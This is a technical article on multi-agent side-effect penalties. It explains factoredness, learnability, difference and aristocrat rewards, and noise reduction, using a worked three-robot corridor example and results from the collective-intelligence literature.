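# Factored and learnable penalties for one agent's share in side effects

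## The problem: charging one agent for harm that several cause

In AI safety research, a side effect is an unwanted change that a machine makes to its surroundings while doing its assigned job. For example, a delivery robot might deliver its parcels but scrape the paint off every door frame. With one robot, the designer can reduce its reward for each scrape. Several robots, however, may together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse where robots move shelves. Each robot plans from a model of its own task, and by itself it gets in nobody's way. When several of them take large shelves through the same narrow corridor at once, the people who work there can't get through. Each robot's model was good enough for its own job but left out the combined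 effect of the robots' actions.

To address this, a designer first needs a measure of the damage. Total harm, H, is a single number that scores all the side effects of the agents' joint behaviour, and lower is better. (An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a trading program or a language model.) Choosing the scoring rule is hard, since somebody has to decide how a blocked corridor compares with a crushed parcel. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume a central monitor that already has the rule, either from its builders or from human feedback.

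The designer could try to use H to compute the best joint plan and give each agent its part. This works for a few robots, but the number of joint plans multiplies with every agent added. Three robots with two routes each have eight joint plans, and twenty have more than a million. So in large systems designers usually let each agent plan or learn by itself, and influence it through the reward it receives. A penalty is the amount the designer charges one agent because of the total harm, separately from its reward for the task. But H is a single number for all the agents together. The designer has to turn it into a number for each agent, so that an agent that keeps its own number down also keeps H down.

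Warehouses are a simple case because one firm owns all the robots. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers markets in which many AI agents trade services, and proposes that agents pay directly for the costs they impose on others, as under a Pigouvian tax (a tax that makes the price of an activity include the damage it does to third parties). One of its examples is a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. The proposed fee on each submission would rise with its similarity to existing entries, so an entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive to submit. The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even useful, and that the fee would need an estimate of information value fitted to each problem. It is therefore easier to accept the principle of charging for harm than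 to find the right amount to charge a particular agent.

### Three robots and a corridor

In a small version of the warehouse, three identical robots each have to cross the building. Each can take the corridor, which takes no extra time or energy, or a detour, which takes 15 extra units. Workers also use the corridor. One robot there doesn't bother them, but two block the way and cause 24 units of harm. A third raises the harm only to 32, since the way is already blocked. The figures are illustrative, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the same pattern, in which agents that are harmless alone cause harm together.

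| Robots in the corridor | Cost of detours | Total harm H | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| 3 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The best outcome is one robot in the corridor and two on the detour, at a total cost of 30. Without a penalty, all three robots take the corridor because each saves 15 by doing so, and the total is 32. Closing the corridor to robots raises the total to 45. A designer who considered only harm would still close it, which is why each robot's objective has to include both the penalty for harm and the cost of the task.

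Suppose two robots are in the corridor and cause a total harm of 24. Neither would cause any harm alone, so removing either one would reduce the harm to zero. In that sense, each is responsible for all of it. An inspector who watched only one robot would see it do the same thing whether or not harm occurred. The useful quantity is marginal harm, the change in total harm when one agent changes its action and the others do not. For a robot that switches from the detour to the corridor, marginal harm is 0 if the corridor is empty, 24 if one robot is already there and 8 if two are.

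### Two tests from NASA

The standard tests for such a charge come from NASA's Ames Research Center, where David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues worked from 1999 on a framework they called COIN, short for collective intelligence. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) is about systems of many learning machines, such as satellites, planetary rovers or network routers, with little or no central control. A single number, the "world utility", rates how well the whole system does. Wolpert and Tumer asked what private reward each machine should receive so that world utility is high when every machine pursues its own reward.

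Work on this problem has dealt with side effects from the beginning. Conventional routers send each packet along the path they estimate to be quickest. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer objected that such routers don't account for the bottlenecks they create for the whole network, and reported that a network using rewards the three had designed carried more traffic.

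A penalty has the opposite sign to COIN's rewards, because it goes up when things go badly, but the rest of the theory still applies. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) already uses the penalty's sign, with a global quantity for the system to minimise. For penalties, the two tests are as follows.

- A penalty is **factored** if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, a change by one agent raises its penalty if and only if it raises total harm.
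- A penalty is **learnable** if it depends strongly on the agent's own action and weakly on what the others do.

The tests guard against different failures. If a penalty is easy to learn from but not factored, the agent may learn quickly and well to do the wrong thing. If the penalty is factored but hard to learn from, it is always correct, but the agent can't tell which of its actions caused it.

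Wolpert and Tumer also pointed out that an engineer can choose a machine's entire reward, whereas a legislator can only add fines to what people already want. The engineer therefore doesn't need auctions or similar mechanisms to get honest answers from the machine. This holds for the warehouse, but much less well for a market of agents with different owners, where a penalty is a fine added to existing incentives.

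### The two extreme designs

The simplest factored design is the team penalty, under which the designer charges every agent for all of the harm. It always passes the first test, because the penalty equals total harm. But the penalty also depends on what the other agents do, which makes it harder to learn from. Suppose a robot takes the detour on Monday while the other two block the corridor, and its penalty is 24. On Tuesday it uses the corridor alone, and its penalty is 0. Those two days make the detour look like the harmful choice. The robot can average out such coincidences over many days, and with only two other robots this won't take very long. In a large system, however, the effect of one agent's action is, in Wolpert and Tumer's word, "swamped" by everything else that goes into the total.

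In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert compare this to paying employees in stock options. The options align each employee's interests with the company's, but they work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly see how a day's work affects the share price. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes a practical burden as well. Rewarding each router with the system-wide score means sending it the throughput of the entire network at every step.

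The own-action penalty, at the opposite end, depends only on what the agent itself does. An example is a toll of 20 for entering the corridor. This penalty is easy to learn from, because the robot pays 20 if it enters and nothing if it stays out, whatever the others do. It is also the right kind of charge for harm that each agent does by itself, like the scraped door frames. It works badly in the corridor, where a robot that enters when the corridor is empty pays 20 for no harm. And because the robots are identical, they all respond to a single toll in the same way. Below 15 they all take the corridor, at a total cost of 32, and above 15 they all take the detour, at 45. No uniform toll gives them a reason to split up, with one robot on one route and two on the other.

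The designer could let one robot in free and charge the other two. That produces the best outcome, but only because the designer worked it out beforehand and set the tolls to match. If the robot with free entry breaks down, the other two keep taking the detour even though the corridor is empty.

### The design in between

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a signal between these extremes. Its penalty form, the difference penalty, is the total harm minus the harm that would have occurred if this agent had taken a fixed reference action and the others had acted as they did. They called the reward version the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film, because one natural comparison is with a world in which the agent had never existed. If the reference action in the corridor example is the detour, the penalty for a robot on the detour is always 0, even on the Monday when the other two block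 the corridor. The penalty for a robot in the corridor is its marginal harm, which is 0, 24 or 8 depending on the other robots there. The penalty still varies with what the others do, but it excludes the harm that would have happened without this robot.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chose one of seven nights to go to a bar, and a night was best with six visitors. Agents that received the system-wide reward eventually reached the best possible attendance, after 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted equally. Agents that received the difference reward got there about five times faster in the one-night version and more than thirty times faster in the seven-night version. The researchers also tried dividing each night's reward equally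 among the agents who came, which they regarded as the natural choice. This did very badly, and attendance got worse as the agents learned, because every agent had a reason to crowd into the same night and share a shrinking total.

The bar is an easy setting for the difference reward because the agents affect one another only through attendance, and each can work out its own reward from one figure, the headcount on the night it went. The same contrast appears in teams of language models, which Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) study in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one example, each model writes an answer, a router picks one, and only that answer earns a reward. Giving the reward to every model pushes each in the right direction on average, but the other models' luck adds noise to each update. Rewarding only the model whose answer the router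 picked is biased. Suppose the router picks the first model's answer 80% of the time and a second model's otherwise, and both answers are correct. The first model then earns 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without it.

Ben-Gal and Tong's alternative subtracts from the reward a baseline that doesn't depend on the model's own output. The difference penalty belongs to the same family. With nine models solving school mathematics problems, one such signal learned faster than the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three models, training showed no difference between the signals. This fits the stock-option example and suggests that the team penalty might be enough for a designer with only three robots, but that the case for a better penalty grows with the number of agents.

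The difference penalty is still not perfect on both tests. Wolpert and Tumer warned in 1999 that a designer can't, in general, have perfect factoredness and perfect learnability together. In their small example, two agents each pick a positive or negative number, and the system's score is the product of the two. Whether an agent helps by raising its number depends on the sign of the other's, so a reward based only on its own number will sometimes reward it for lowering the score. The corridor has the same problem, because a robot that goes in may add 0, 24 or 8 to total harm, depending entirely on the other two. Can a penalty pass both tests well enough to be useful, and when it can't, what prevents it?

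## Testing whether the penalty moves with total harm

A designer can write the test for a factored penalty as a formula. Let a be the agent's action, b everything the others do, H(a, b) the total harm and p(a, b) the penalty. The penalty is factored if, for every b and every two actions a and a′,

p(a, b) > p(a′, b) if and only if H(a, b) > H(a′, b).

This also means that two actions that cause equal harm must have equal penalties, since neither penalty may be higher than the other. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training teams of language models that act in turn, uses an equivalent condition that is easier to program. The change in the agent's signal must have the same sign (plus, minus or zero) as the change in the team's result.

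A router that counts only its own delays fails the test. Suppose each packet on a shared path takes 2 units of time if it is alone and 4 if there are two, and another router's packet is already on it. Our router can use that path or a private one that takes 5. The shared path is faster for its own packet, at 4 instead of 5, but it slows the other packet from 2 to 4, so the total delay is 8 instead of 7. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* analyses a network of this shape and gives the correct rule, which is to compare the private path's delay with the whole increase in delay on the shared path.

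The definition deliberately covers only one agent's change at a time and puts no limit on how that change affects other agents' penalties. Wolpert and colleagues considered a looser requirement, that any change which improves every agent's score must also improve the system's. This requirement is too weak, because any scheme whose private scores add up to the system's score meets it, including the equal division that ruined attendance in the bar problem.

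### Which penalties pass

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, give a theorem that describes every signal that passes. For penalties, it says that p is factored exactly when it has the form

p(a, b) = F(b, H(a, b)),

where F goes up whenever H goes up and b stays the same. To see why, fix b. Actions with equal harm must have equal penalties, so the agent's action can affect the penalty only through H. More harm must also mean a higher penalty, so F has to be increasing. Conversely, an increasing function of H always puts the agent's actions in the same order as H does. (In the original theorem, b is everything the agent cannot affect. This is the same as the others' actions when everyone chooses at once, but not when the others can see what the agent did and respond.)

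The theorem leaves the designer a lot of freedom, since F can be a different function for each b. In the corridor, the penalty would still be factored if the designer set the penalties to 0, 1 and 1,000 instead of the marginal harms of 0, 24 and 8.

A difference penalty has the form H(a, b) − r(b), where H is total harm and r is the reference term. When the agent switches actions, r(b) stays the same, so the penalty changes by exactly as much as total harm. Every difference penalty is therefore exactly factored, which is stronger than the test requires. The reference term can be the harm with this robot on the detour, the harm with this robot absent, or a fixed-weight average of the harm over the robot's possible actions. It can also be zero, which gives the team penalty.

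The only requirement is that the reference term must not depend on the agent's own action. *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) describes this as necessary and sufficient if the guarantee is to hold whatever function the designer uses for the reference term. A reviewer can therefore check a difference penalty by looking at what goes into the reference term, without running a simulation. Dependence on the agent's action can be easy to miss. Suppose a designer wants to penalize only unusual harm, and so subtracts the harm that is normal for the number of robots now in the corridor. A robot that enters raises this number, so the reference term rises together with total harm and the robot receives no penalty for blocking the corridor.

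### When a penalty can ignore the other agents

A perfectly learnable penalty wouldn't depend on b. It would be an own-action penalty, p(a), which ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. To be factored, it has to match the order that H gives, ties included. An own-action penalty can do this only if H's order is also the same for every b, in which case any set of charges in that order will be factored. This is why the two properties generally conflict, as Tumer and Wolpert describe.

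Scraped door frames meet the condition. If total harm is the number of scrapes, each robot's own count is an exactly factored penalty. If harm rises with the square of the total number of scrapes, a robot's own count still moves in the same direction as total harm, but no longer by the same amount. An own-action penalty is exactly factored only if the agent's marginal harm is the same whatever the others do. If this is true of every agent, total harm is a sum of separate harms, and the problem of joint harm doesn't arise.

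The corridor nearly meets the condition. Entering never reduces harm, so a penalty of 20 for entering never moves in the opposite direction to H. The condition fails only when the corridor is empty, because entering is then as harmless as the detour but still incurs the penalty.

The same condition appears in research on training teams of agents. In *QMIX* (2018), each agent keeps a value for each of its own actions, and a network combines these into a value for the team's joint action. The joint value never falls when one of the agents' own values rises. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the method, requires each agent's values to rank its actions in the same order as the joint value does, which is the definition of factored applied to an own-action signal. The method can't exactly represent tasks in which an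 agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. *MAVEN* (2019) notes that the team may still learn to behave well on such tasks. An own-action penalty can likewise fail the test and still lead to good choices, for instance if it is wrong only in situations that rarely arise.

In maintenance, the cost of getting this wrong depends on how much redundancy a system has. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems of two components, each with an agent that decides whether to repair it. Preventing a failure takes both repairs in a series system but only one in a parallel system. When Bhustali and colleagues fitted the joint rewards with a sum of values, one for each agent's own action, both systems gave the same preferences. Each agent's value for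 repairing exceeded its value for not repairing by half the cost of a failure minus the cost of its repair. When failures are expensive, both agents therefore repair, which is correct in series but wastes a repair in parallel. The series system doesn't strictly meet the condition either, because repairing one component wastes money if the other agent does nothing. The fitted values identify the best joint action in that system but get some other comparisons wrong.

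Bhustali and colleagues also simulated four-component systems. On average, decentralised learning methods did 0.3% worse than a near-optimal central plan in the series system and 10.3% worse in the parallel one. The gap reflects the general difficulty of coordinating when there is redundancy. Only part of it can come from the ordering problem, because some of these methods don't use own-action values.

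The same kind of fit is easy for the corridor. The other two robots can choose their routes in four ways, for which our robot's marginal harm is 0, 24, 24 and 8. The best-fitting toll is the average of these, 14. Like any toll below 15, it leads all three robots to enter, for a total cost of 32. At exactly 15, both routes are equally good for each robot. They might happen to split in the way that gives the lowest total cost, 30, but nothing would keep them in that split. If each robot entered at random with the same probability, the average total cost would be between 32 and 45, whatever the probability.

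A designer who chooses a difference penalty can unintentionally end up with an own-action penalty by estimating total harm with a model that adds up one term per agent. Subtracting the reference term cancels the other agents' terms and leaves only the agent's own. Deshmukh and colleagues use an additive model to make estimation less demanding. They prove that the resulting bias disappears when the model fits exactly, and they add terms for pairs of agents to handle a game in which the agents' effects interact. In the corridor, an additive model would turn a difference penalty that passes the test in theory into an own-action penalty of 14.

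### Direction isn't enough once there is a task

If agents cared only about their penalties, a factored penalty would be enough to make them eventually stop changing their plans. Each time an agent lowered its penalty, total harm would fall, and with a finite number of joint plans, this couldn't go on forever. Game theorists would call total harm, with its sign reversed, an ordinal potential, which *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines as a single function that rises exactly when an agent gains by changing its own action. *On incremental deployability* (2018) describes Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's general result that such improvements always end in a finite game exactly when the game has a slightly weaker kind of potential.

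But robots also have parcels to deliver, and an agent that weighs a penalty against a task responds to the size of the penalty. Suppose two robots, A and B, each save 15 by taking a shortcut, and each adds 10 units of harm by doing so, whatever the other does. The designer sets A's penalty for taking the shortcut at 10 when B is off it and 20 when B is on it. B's penalty is 20 when A is off it and 10 when A is on it. Both penalties are factored, since taking the shortcut always raises both the penalty and total harm. If both robots start off the shortcut, A takes it because its penalty is only 10, and B follows for the same reason. A's penalty is now 20, so it leaves. That raises B's penalty to 20, so B leaves too, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

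An exactly factored penalty prevents this, provided that each agent's task cost depends only on its own action. Let c(a) be the agent's task cost. When the agent changes its action,

change in its own cost = change in c + change in p = change in c + change in H.

The other agents' task costs haven't changed, so this is also the change in the total cost of tasks and harm. An agent that lowers its own cost lowers the total by the same amount. The argument would fail if robots in the corridor also slowed one another down, because a robot that entered would delay the others, and neither its task cost nor its penalty would include that delay. The designer could fix this by counting the others' delays as part of total harm, or by building the difference signal from the total cost instead of H alone.

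In the corridor, the outcome can depend heavily on the weight by which the designer multiplies the difference penalty. With a weight of one half, the penalty for entering is 0, 12 or 4. Each is less than the 15 that a detour adds, so all three robots go in, and the total is 32. This happens for any weight below 0.625. With a weight of three, the penalties are 0, 72 and 24, and the robots settle only when exactly one of them is in the corridor, which gives the best total of 30. Overweighting the penalty happens to work here, for any weight above 1.875, but it isn't a safe rule. If each detour added 20 instead of 15, the best plan would be for all three robots to use the corridor, for a total of 32, but a weight of three would leave two of them on the detour, for a total of 40.

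A designer can avoid the question of scale by giving harm strict priority over the task. Each robot then minimises its penalty first, and considers its task cost only when choosing between actions with the same penalty. Only ties and the direction of a difference in penalty matter, not its size. With the difference penalty, a robot enters the corridor only if it is empty, and the total is 30. With a toll of 20, however small the toll's weight, no robot enters and the total is 45, because the toll breaks the tie that would have let one robot through. Under strict priority, a robot will also accept any delay to avoid the slightest harm. The rule is fragile when the penalty is an estimate, since an error of 0.01 can break a tie and decide the route.

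### Stable outcomes that are not the best

With the difference penalty at its normal size, each robot in the corridor example faces the following choice.

| Other robots in the corridor | Cost of entering | Cost of the detour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | Corridor |
| 1 | 24 | 15 | Detour |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | Corridor |

One robot in the corridor and two on the detour is stable, since the robot in the corridor has no penalty and either of the others would incur 24 by joining it, compared with 15 on the detour. The total of harm and detours is 30, the lowest possible. Three robots in the corridor is also stable, because each incurs a penalty of 8 there and would incur 15 on the detour. The total is then 32, and no robot can lower it alone. If one leaves, harm falls by only 8 and the detour adds 15, so the total rises to 39. Two robots would have to leave together to lower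 the total.

The outcome depends on where the robots start. If they start from a random joint plan and take turns, in random order, switching to whichever option scores better, they end up at 30 three times out of four and at 32 otherwise. The worst start, with all three in the corridor, is also the most likely in practice, because that is where they are without a penalty. If a designer then adds a correct difference penalty, their behaviour will not change.

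Choosing another reference term won't help. All exactly factored penalties change by the same amount when an agent changes its action, so they have the same stable outcomes, and the team penalty would also leave the robots in the corridor. When task costs are separate, an exactly factored penalty does guarantee that the best joint plan is one of the stable outcomes. The total is already at its minimum there, so no agent can gain by changing its own action.

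Wolpert and Tumer conclude that a factored system can't have a tragedy of the commons, in which agents that pursue their own interests ruin a shared resource. This is true of a single agent's choices, because no agent can gain by making the total worse. But the group can still settle on a worse total than it could reach together. They are more careful in their mathematics, where they state that world utility is at a critical point, such as a local maximum, when every agent is doing the best it can given the others. To lower the total from 32 to 30, the designer needs something besides a better penalty, such as a way for two robots to agree to move together, or a restart with the corridor empty.

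### Scoring a penalty on data

Outside small examples, a designer can't check every action against everything the others might do. Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer, who worked on teams of simulated planetary rovers, proposed a score called the degree of factoredness. The designer samples pairs of joint plans that differ only in one agent's action, and multiplies the change in the agent's signal by the change in the system's score. The degree of factoredness is the share of pairs for which this product is positive:

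degree = (pairs with change in p × change in H > 0) ÷ (all pairs).

This works well when almost every action changes the system's score. Harm data are different because most actions cause no harm. If a change of action leaves total harm the same, the product is zero, and the pair counts as a failure even when the penalty correctly stays the same. If a warehouse's records allow 1,000 comparisons and harm changes in only 10 of them, a perfect penalty would score 1%.

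Counting zero products as successes is no better, because a designer who set no penalty would get a product of zero every time and so a perfect score. Requiring the two changes to have the same sign, as Deshmukh and colleagues' definition does, is correct for each pair, but the average can still mislead. In the warehouse with 1,000 comparisons, a designer who set no penalty would still score 99%.

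It is better to report separately on the comparisons in which harm changed and those in which it didn't. In the corridor, one robot's choice of route gives four comparisons, one for each combination of the other two robots' choices, and harm changes in three of them.

| Penalty | Product above zero | Product zero or above | Same sign | Correct when harm changes | Correct when harm is tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
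| Difference penalty | 75% | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Toll of 20 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The first column of percentages is Agogino and Tumer's score, which doesn't distinguish the difference penalty from the toll. The last two columns do, and they also show what kind of mistake each penalty makes. A low score when harm changes means agents can do damage without being penalized, or even gain from it. A low score on ties means agents are penalized for harmless actions and will accept needless delays. A designer may well care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

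Two measurements of harm rarely match exactly, because sensors and human raters are noisy. The designer therefore has to decide, before looking at the results, how small a change in harm counts as no change, and set a similar threshold for the penalty. Weighting each mistake by the amount of harm involved also makes sense, so that a penalty that misses one crushed parcel doesn't look better than one that misses two scratches.

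None of these scores measures size. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) proposes an "alignment factor" for language-model tasks divided among several agents, defined as the largest gap between the reward for the whole task and the average of rewards based on each agent's own output. This compares levels, which can mislead because adding 100 to every agent's penalty could move the alignment factor by 100 without changing what any agent does. Comparing changes is better for a penalty. The largest gap between the change in the penalty and the change in total harm is 0 for any difference penalty, and 20 for a toll of 20, which occurs when the corridor is empty. The paper also suggests replacing the maximum with a high percentile of the gaps, such as the 95th, for a steadier estimate. This is risky for side effects because the worst 5% of cases may include most of the serious harm.

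A penalty doesn't always need a perfect score. In simulations with 50 agents, Wolpert and Lawson found that some signals that were not exactly factored, but had much less noise from the other agents, consistently did better than factored ones. But they measured the system's overall performance, and a good average can hide a few comparisons in which an agent gains by causing serious harm. A reviewer should check each of those comparisons before accepting a penalty with an imperfect score.

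## Measuring and reducing the noise from other agents

All exactly factored penalties give an agent the same incentives, but the agent may take far longer to learn them from one penalty than from another. When a robot is trying to learn the effect of its own choice, variation from the other robots is noise. A designer can remove much of this noise by choosing a good reference term.

### Learnability as a ratio

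Wolpert and colleagues defined learnability in 1999 as a ratio of two sensitivities. As before, a is the agent's action, b is everything the others do, and p is the penalty:

learnability = (change in p for a small change in a) ÷ (change in p for a small change in b).

Both changes are absolute values. An own-action penalty has a denominator of zero, so its learnability is infinite. A difference penalty, H(a, b) − r(b), has the same numerator as the team penalty. Its denominator is smaller if the other agents affect r(b) in nearly the same way as they affect H, because most of their influence cancels. For the bar problem with 168 agents, Wolpert and colleagues put the difference reward's learnability at about 11 times that of the system-wide reward. The ratio is only a rough guide to learning speed, since the actual gain was fivefold in one version of the problem and more than thirtyfold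 in the other.

A robot with two routes can't make a small change to its action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use a version that compares averages. In simplified form, for two actions a and a′, it is

learnability = |mean of p after a − mean of p after a′| ÷ √(noise variance).

The noise variance is how much p varies when the agent repeats the same action, averaged over its actions.

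Suppose each of the three robots in the corridor example tosses a coin to choose its route. The corridor then has no other robots in it a quarter of the time, one half the time, and two a quarter of the time. Under the team penalty, our robot's penalty for entering is 0, 24 or 32 in these three cases, with a mean of 20 and a variance of 144. Its penalty for taking the detour is 0, 0 or 24, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 108. Entering therefore adds 14 on average. The noise variance is the average of the two variances, 126, so the learnability is 14 ÷ √126, or about 1.25.

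Multiplying the penalty by ten doesn't help, because the mean effect rises to 140 but the square root of the noise variance also grows tenfold, leaving the ratio at 1.25. Adding a constant changes neither quantity. Scale does matter for the learning program, which must be set to respond more or less readily to a given difference in penalty. Tumer and Wolpert show theoretically that if one signal is more learnable than another for every pair of actions, an agent will on average choose better with it, provided that the designer scales it appropriately.

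The ratio also gives an estimate of how long learning takes. Its inverse square is the noise variance divided by the square of the mean effect. This is a form of what Wolpert and Lawson called opacity, which is low when an agent can see its own effect clearly. If the robot tries each route n times and compares the averages, the difference between them has a variance of twice the noise variance divided by n. For the effect to be twice as large as its standard error, the robot needs

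n = 8 × noise variance ÷ (mean effect)² = 8 × opacity.

Under the team penalty, the opacity is 126 ÷ 196, or 0.64, and the robot needs about five days on each route. Suppose the building had nine more corridors, each with three robots that also toss coins. Our robot would have no effect on those corridors, but the team penalty would include the harm done there. Each corridor would add 175 to the noise variance, raising it from 126 to 1,701, and our robot would need about 69 days on each route.

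Even this understates the difficulty, because the robot has to weigh the penalty against the 15 units it loses by taking a detour. When the others toss coins, entering the corridor adds 14 to the robot's penalty but avoids that loss, so entering is better by 1. To detect a difference of 1 by the same standard, the robot needs about 1,000 days on each route with one corridor and about 13,600 with ten.

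These figures assume that the other robots keep tossing coins. Learnability depends on how the others behave, so it changes as they learn. Wolpert and Tumer warned that a single value of their gradient-based measure means nothing by itself, and advised using the measure to compare signals. They also advised averaging it over a range of situations, especially ones in which the agents don't yet choose well. There may be hardly any noise once every robot has settled on a route, but by then the robots have little left to learn.

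### How many trials a shared total requires

In the corridors, the noise variance of the team penalty grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, and so does the time needed to learn. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves that there is a limit to how much a better learning program can improve on this.

Their proof uses a very simple problem. Each of n agents has two actions, of which one earns 1 and the other earns 0, and a coin toss decides beforehand which is which. The learner chooses an action for every agent, sees only the average reward, and tries again. Each trial can have only n + 1 different results, so m trials can have at most (n + 1)^m different histories. A learner that doesn't use randomness must give the same final answer after the same history, which limits it to (n + 1)^m possible answers. But any one answer,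 fixed in advance, is right for about half of the agents, and the chance that it is right for nearly all of them shrinks exponentially as n grows. Unless m is large enough, the learner probably has no good answer available. To get within 0.05 of the best average reward, it needs at least

m = (0.32n − 1.39) ÷ ln(n + 1)

trials on some problem of this kind. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to learners that do use randomness.

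The lower bound on the number of trials is roughly proportional to n, the number of agents, but with a small constant. Bagnell and Ng suggest that a city with 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, while their formula gives a minimum of only about 2,800. The minimum is seven trials for 100 agents and zero for three. The bound is therefore of little use for small teams, which may need many more trials than the minimum.

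It is also a worst-case result. The learner in the proof controls every agent and knows what each one did, so the difficulty remains even when agents can see one another's actions. A single total reward has too few possible values to show which of the n agents chose correctly. If the agents' possible rewards were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, instead of all being 1, the total would identify them exactly.

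With separate local rewards, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, the learner knows who those neighbours are, and the agents explore enough to try every local combination. The learner then estimates a model of the whole system and solves it offline, which can take a lot of computation.

Bagnell and Ng also simulated a ring of computers in which a failed machine made its neighbours more likely to fail. With local rewards, agents needed about the same number of examples at every ring size up to more than 100 machines, whereas with the global reward the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But the agents that learned from local rewards had no guarantee of reaching the best cooperative behaviour, so local rewards can have the same defect as own-action penalties.

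A difference penalty avoids the bound because it uses information beyond the total. In the problem from the proof, let the reference action be the first of each agent's two actions. If every agent takes its second action once, each agent's difference signal shows which of its actions is right. To compute these signals, the designer has to know what the total would have been if each agent, one at a time, had acted differently. The total alone doesn't reveal this, so it has to come from a formula, a simulator or an estimate.

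### What to subtract

Any reference term that ignores the agent's own action leaves the penalty exactly factored, so the designer can choose the one that removes the most noise. There are four common choices:

- **A null action.** The designer subtracts the harm there would have been if the agent had done nothing or been absent.
- **Another fixed action.** The comparison is with something definite that the agent could have done, such as entering the corridor.
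- **The average action.** The designer averages the possible actions and works out the harm from the result. In the bar problem, this means replacing a visitor with one-seventh of a visitor on each of the seven nights. It works only if the formula for harm accepts such fractions.
- **The average outcome.** The designer works out the harm for each possible action and averages the results. This gives the aristocrat utility, named for its comparison of an agent's actual action with the average one.

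The average outcome is the best of these in a precise sense. Give each action a a weight f(a), with weights that add up to 1, and let h(b) be the weighted average of H(a, b) over the agent's actions. For any reference value r,

average of (H(a, b) − r)² = average of (H(a, b) − h(b))² + (h(b) − r)².

The designer can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when r = h(b) and positive otherwise. So for every b, the average outcome gives a smaller expected square than any other reference term that ignores the agent's action.

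The reference term h(b), plus any constant, also gives the lowest noise variance. The same identity shows this once the designer subtracts from H(a, b) its mean for each action, because noise is variation around that mean. This result assumes that the other agents choose independently of what the agent does, which can fail when agents act in turn. Since every reference term leaves the mean effect of an action unchanged, the one with the lowest noise variance also has the highest learnability. Tumer and Wolpert reach the same conclusion, under some approximations, for agents that learn from limited data.

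The figures below compare the signals in the corridor when every robot tosses a coin. Each route has three figures, for zero, one and two other robots present.

| Penalty | If the robot enters | If it takes the detour | Mean effect of entering | Noise variance | Learnability | Days on each route to detect a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team penalty | 0, 24, 32 | 0, 0, 24 | 14 | 126 | 1.25 | 1,008 |
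| Difference penalty, detour as reference | 0, 24, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 14 | 54 | 1.91 | 432 |
| Aristocrat utility | 0, 12, 4 | 0, −12, −4 | 14 | 27 | 2.69 | 216 |

Under the aristocrat version, a robot on the detour receives a credit for the harm it avoided, and a robot in the corridor is penalized for only half of its marginal harm. The difference between their penalties is still the full marginal harm. If the building has nine more corridors, the noise variance of the team penalty rises from 126 to 1,701, while the variances of the other two penalties stay at 54 and 27. Harm in the other corridors is the same whichever route our robot takes, so the subtraction removes it.

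The best fixed reference depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose our robot enters the corridor with probability q, and we weight the noise by how often it takes each route. The variance of its marginal harm is 108 while the others toss coins. The noise variance is 108q with the detour as the reference, 108(1 − q) with the corridor as the reference, and 108q(1 − q) for the aristocrat utility. For a robot that enters 90% of the time, these come to 97, 11 and 10. So a designer who can't compute an average outcome can get most of the aristocrat utility's benefit by using the agent's most common action as the reference.

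### Tests of different reference actions

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer compared three reference actions in a new version of the bar problem. Each of 60 simulated agents chose which of seven nights to attend. In the easiest version an agent attended one night a week, and in others it attended up to six. The difference rewards compared the agent's choice with staying home all week, attending every night, or the average action. The average action weighted all of an agent's possible choices equally and was the same for all agents. A fourth group of agents received the system-wide reward.

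Averaged over 20 runs, the average action did well in every version. Staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights increased. Attending every night was a poor reference when agents went out once or twice a week, but it caught up when they went out six nights out of seven. This fits the pattern in the corridor, since attending all seven nights is close to the usual behavior of an agent that goes out six. The system-wide reward did poorly throughout. The researchers gave each reward its own best "temperature", the setting for how randomly agents choose, so differences in scale don't explain the poor result. With one night a week, the average action was also the least sensitive to temperature.

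However, when each agent attends one night a week, staying at home has the practical advantage of requiring only the attendance on the agent's own night, whereas the average action requires attendance figures for all seven nights. If communication is limited, a designer might reasonably accept some extra noise in exchange for a reference term that each agent can compute locally.

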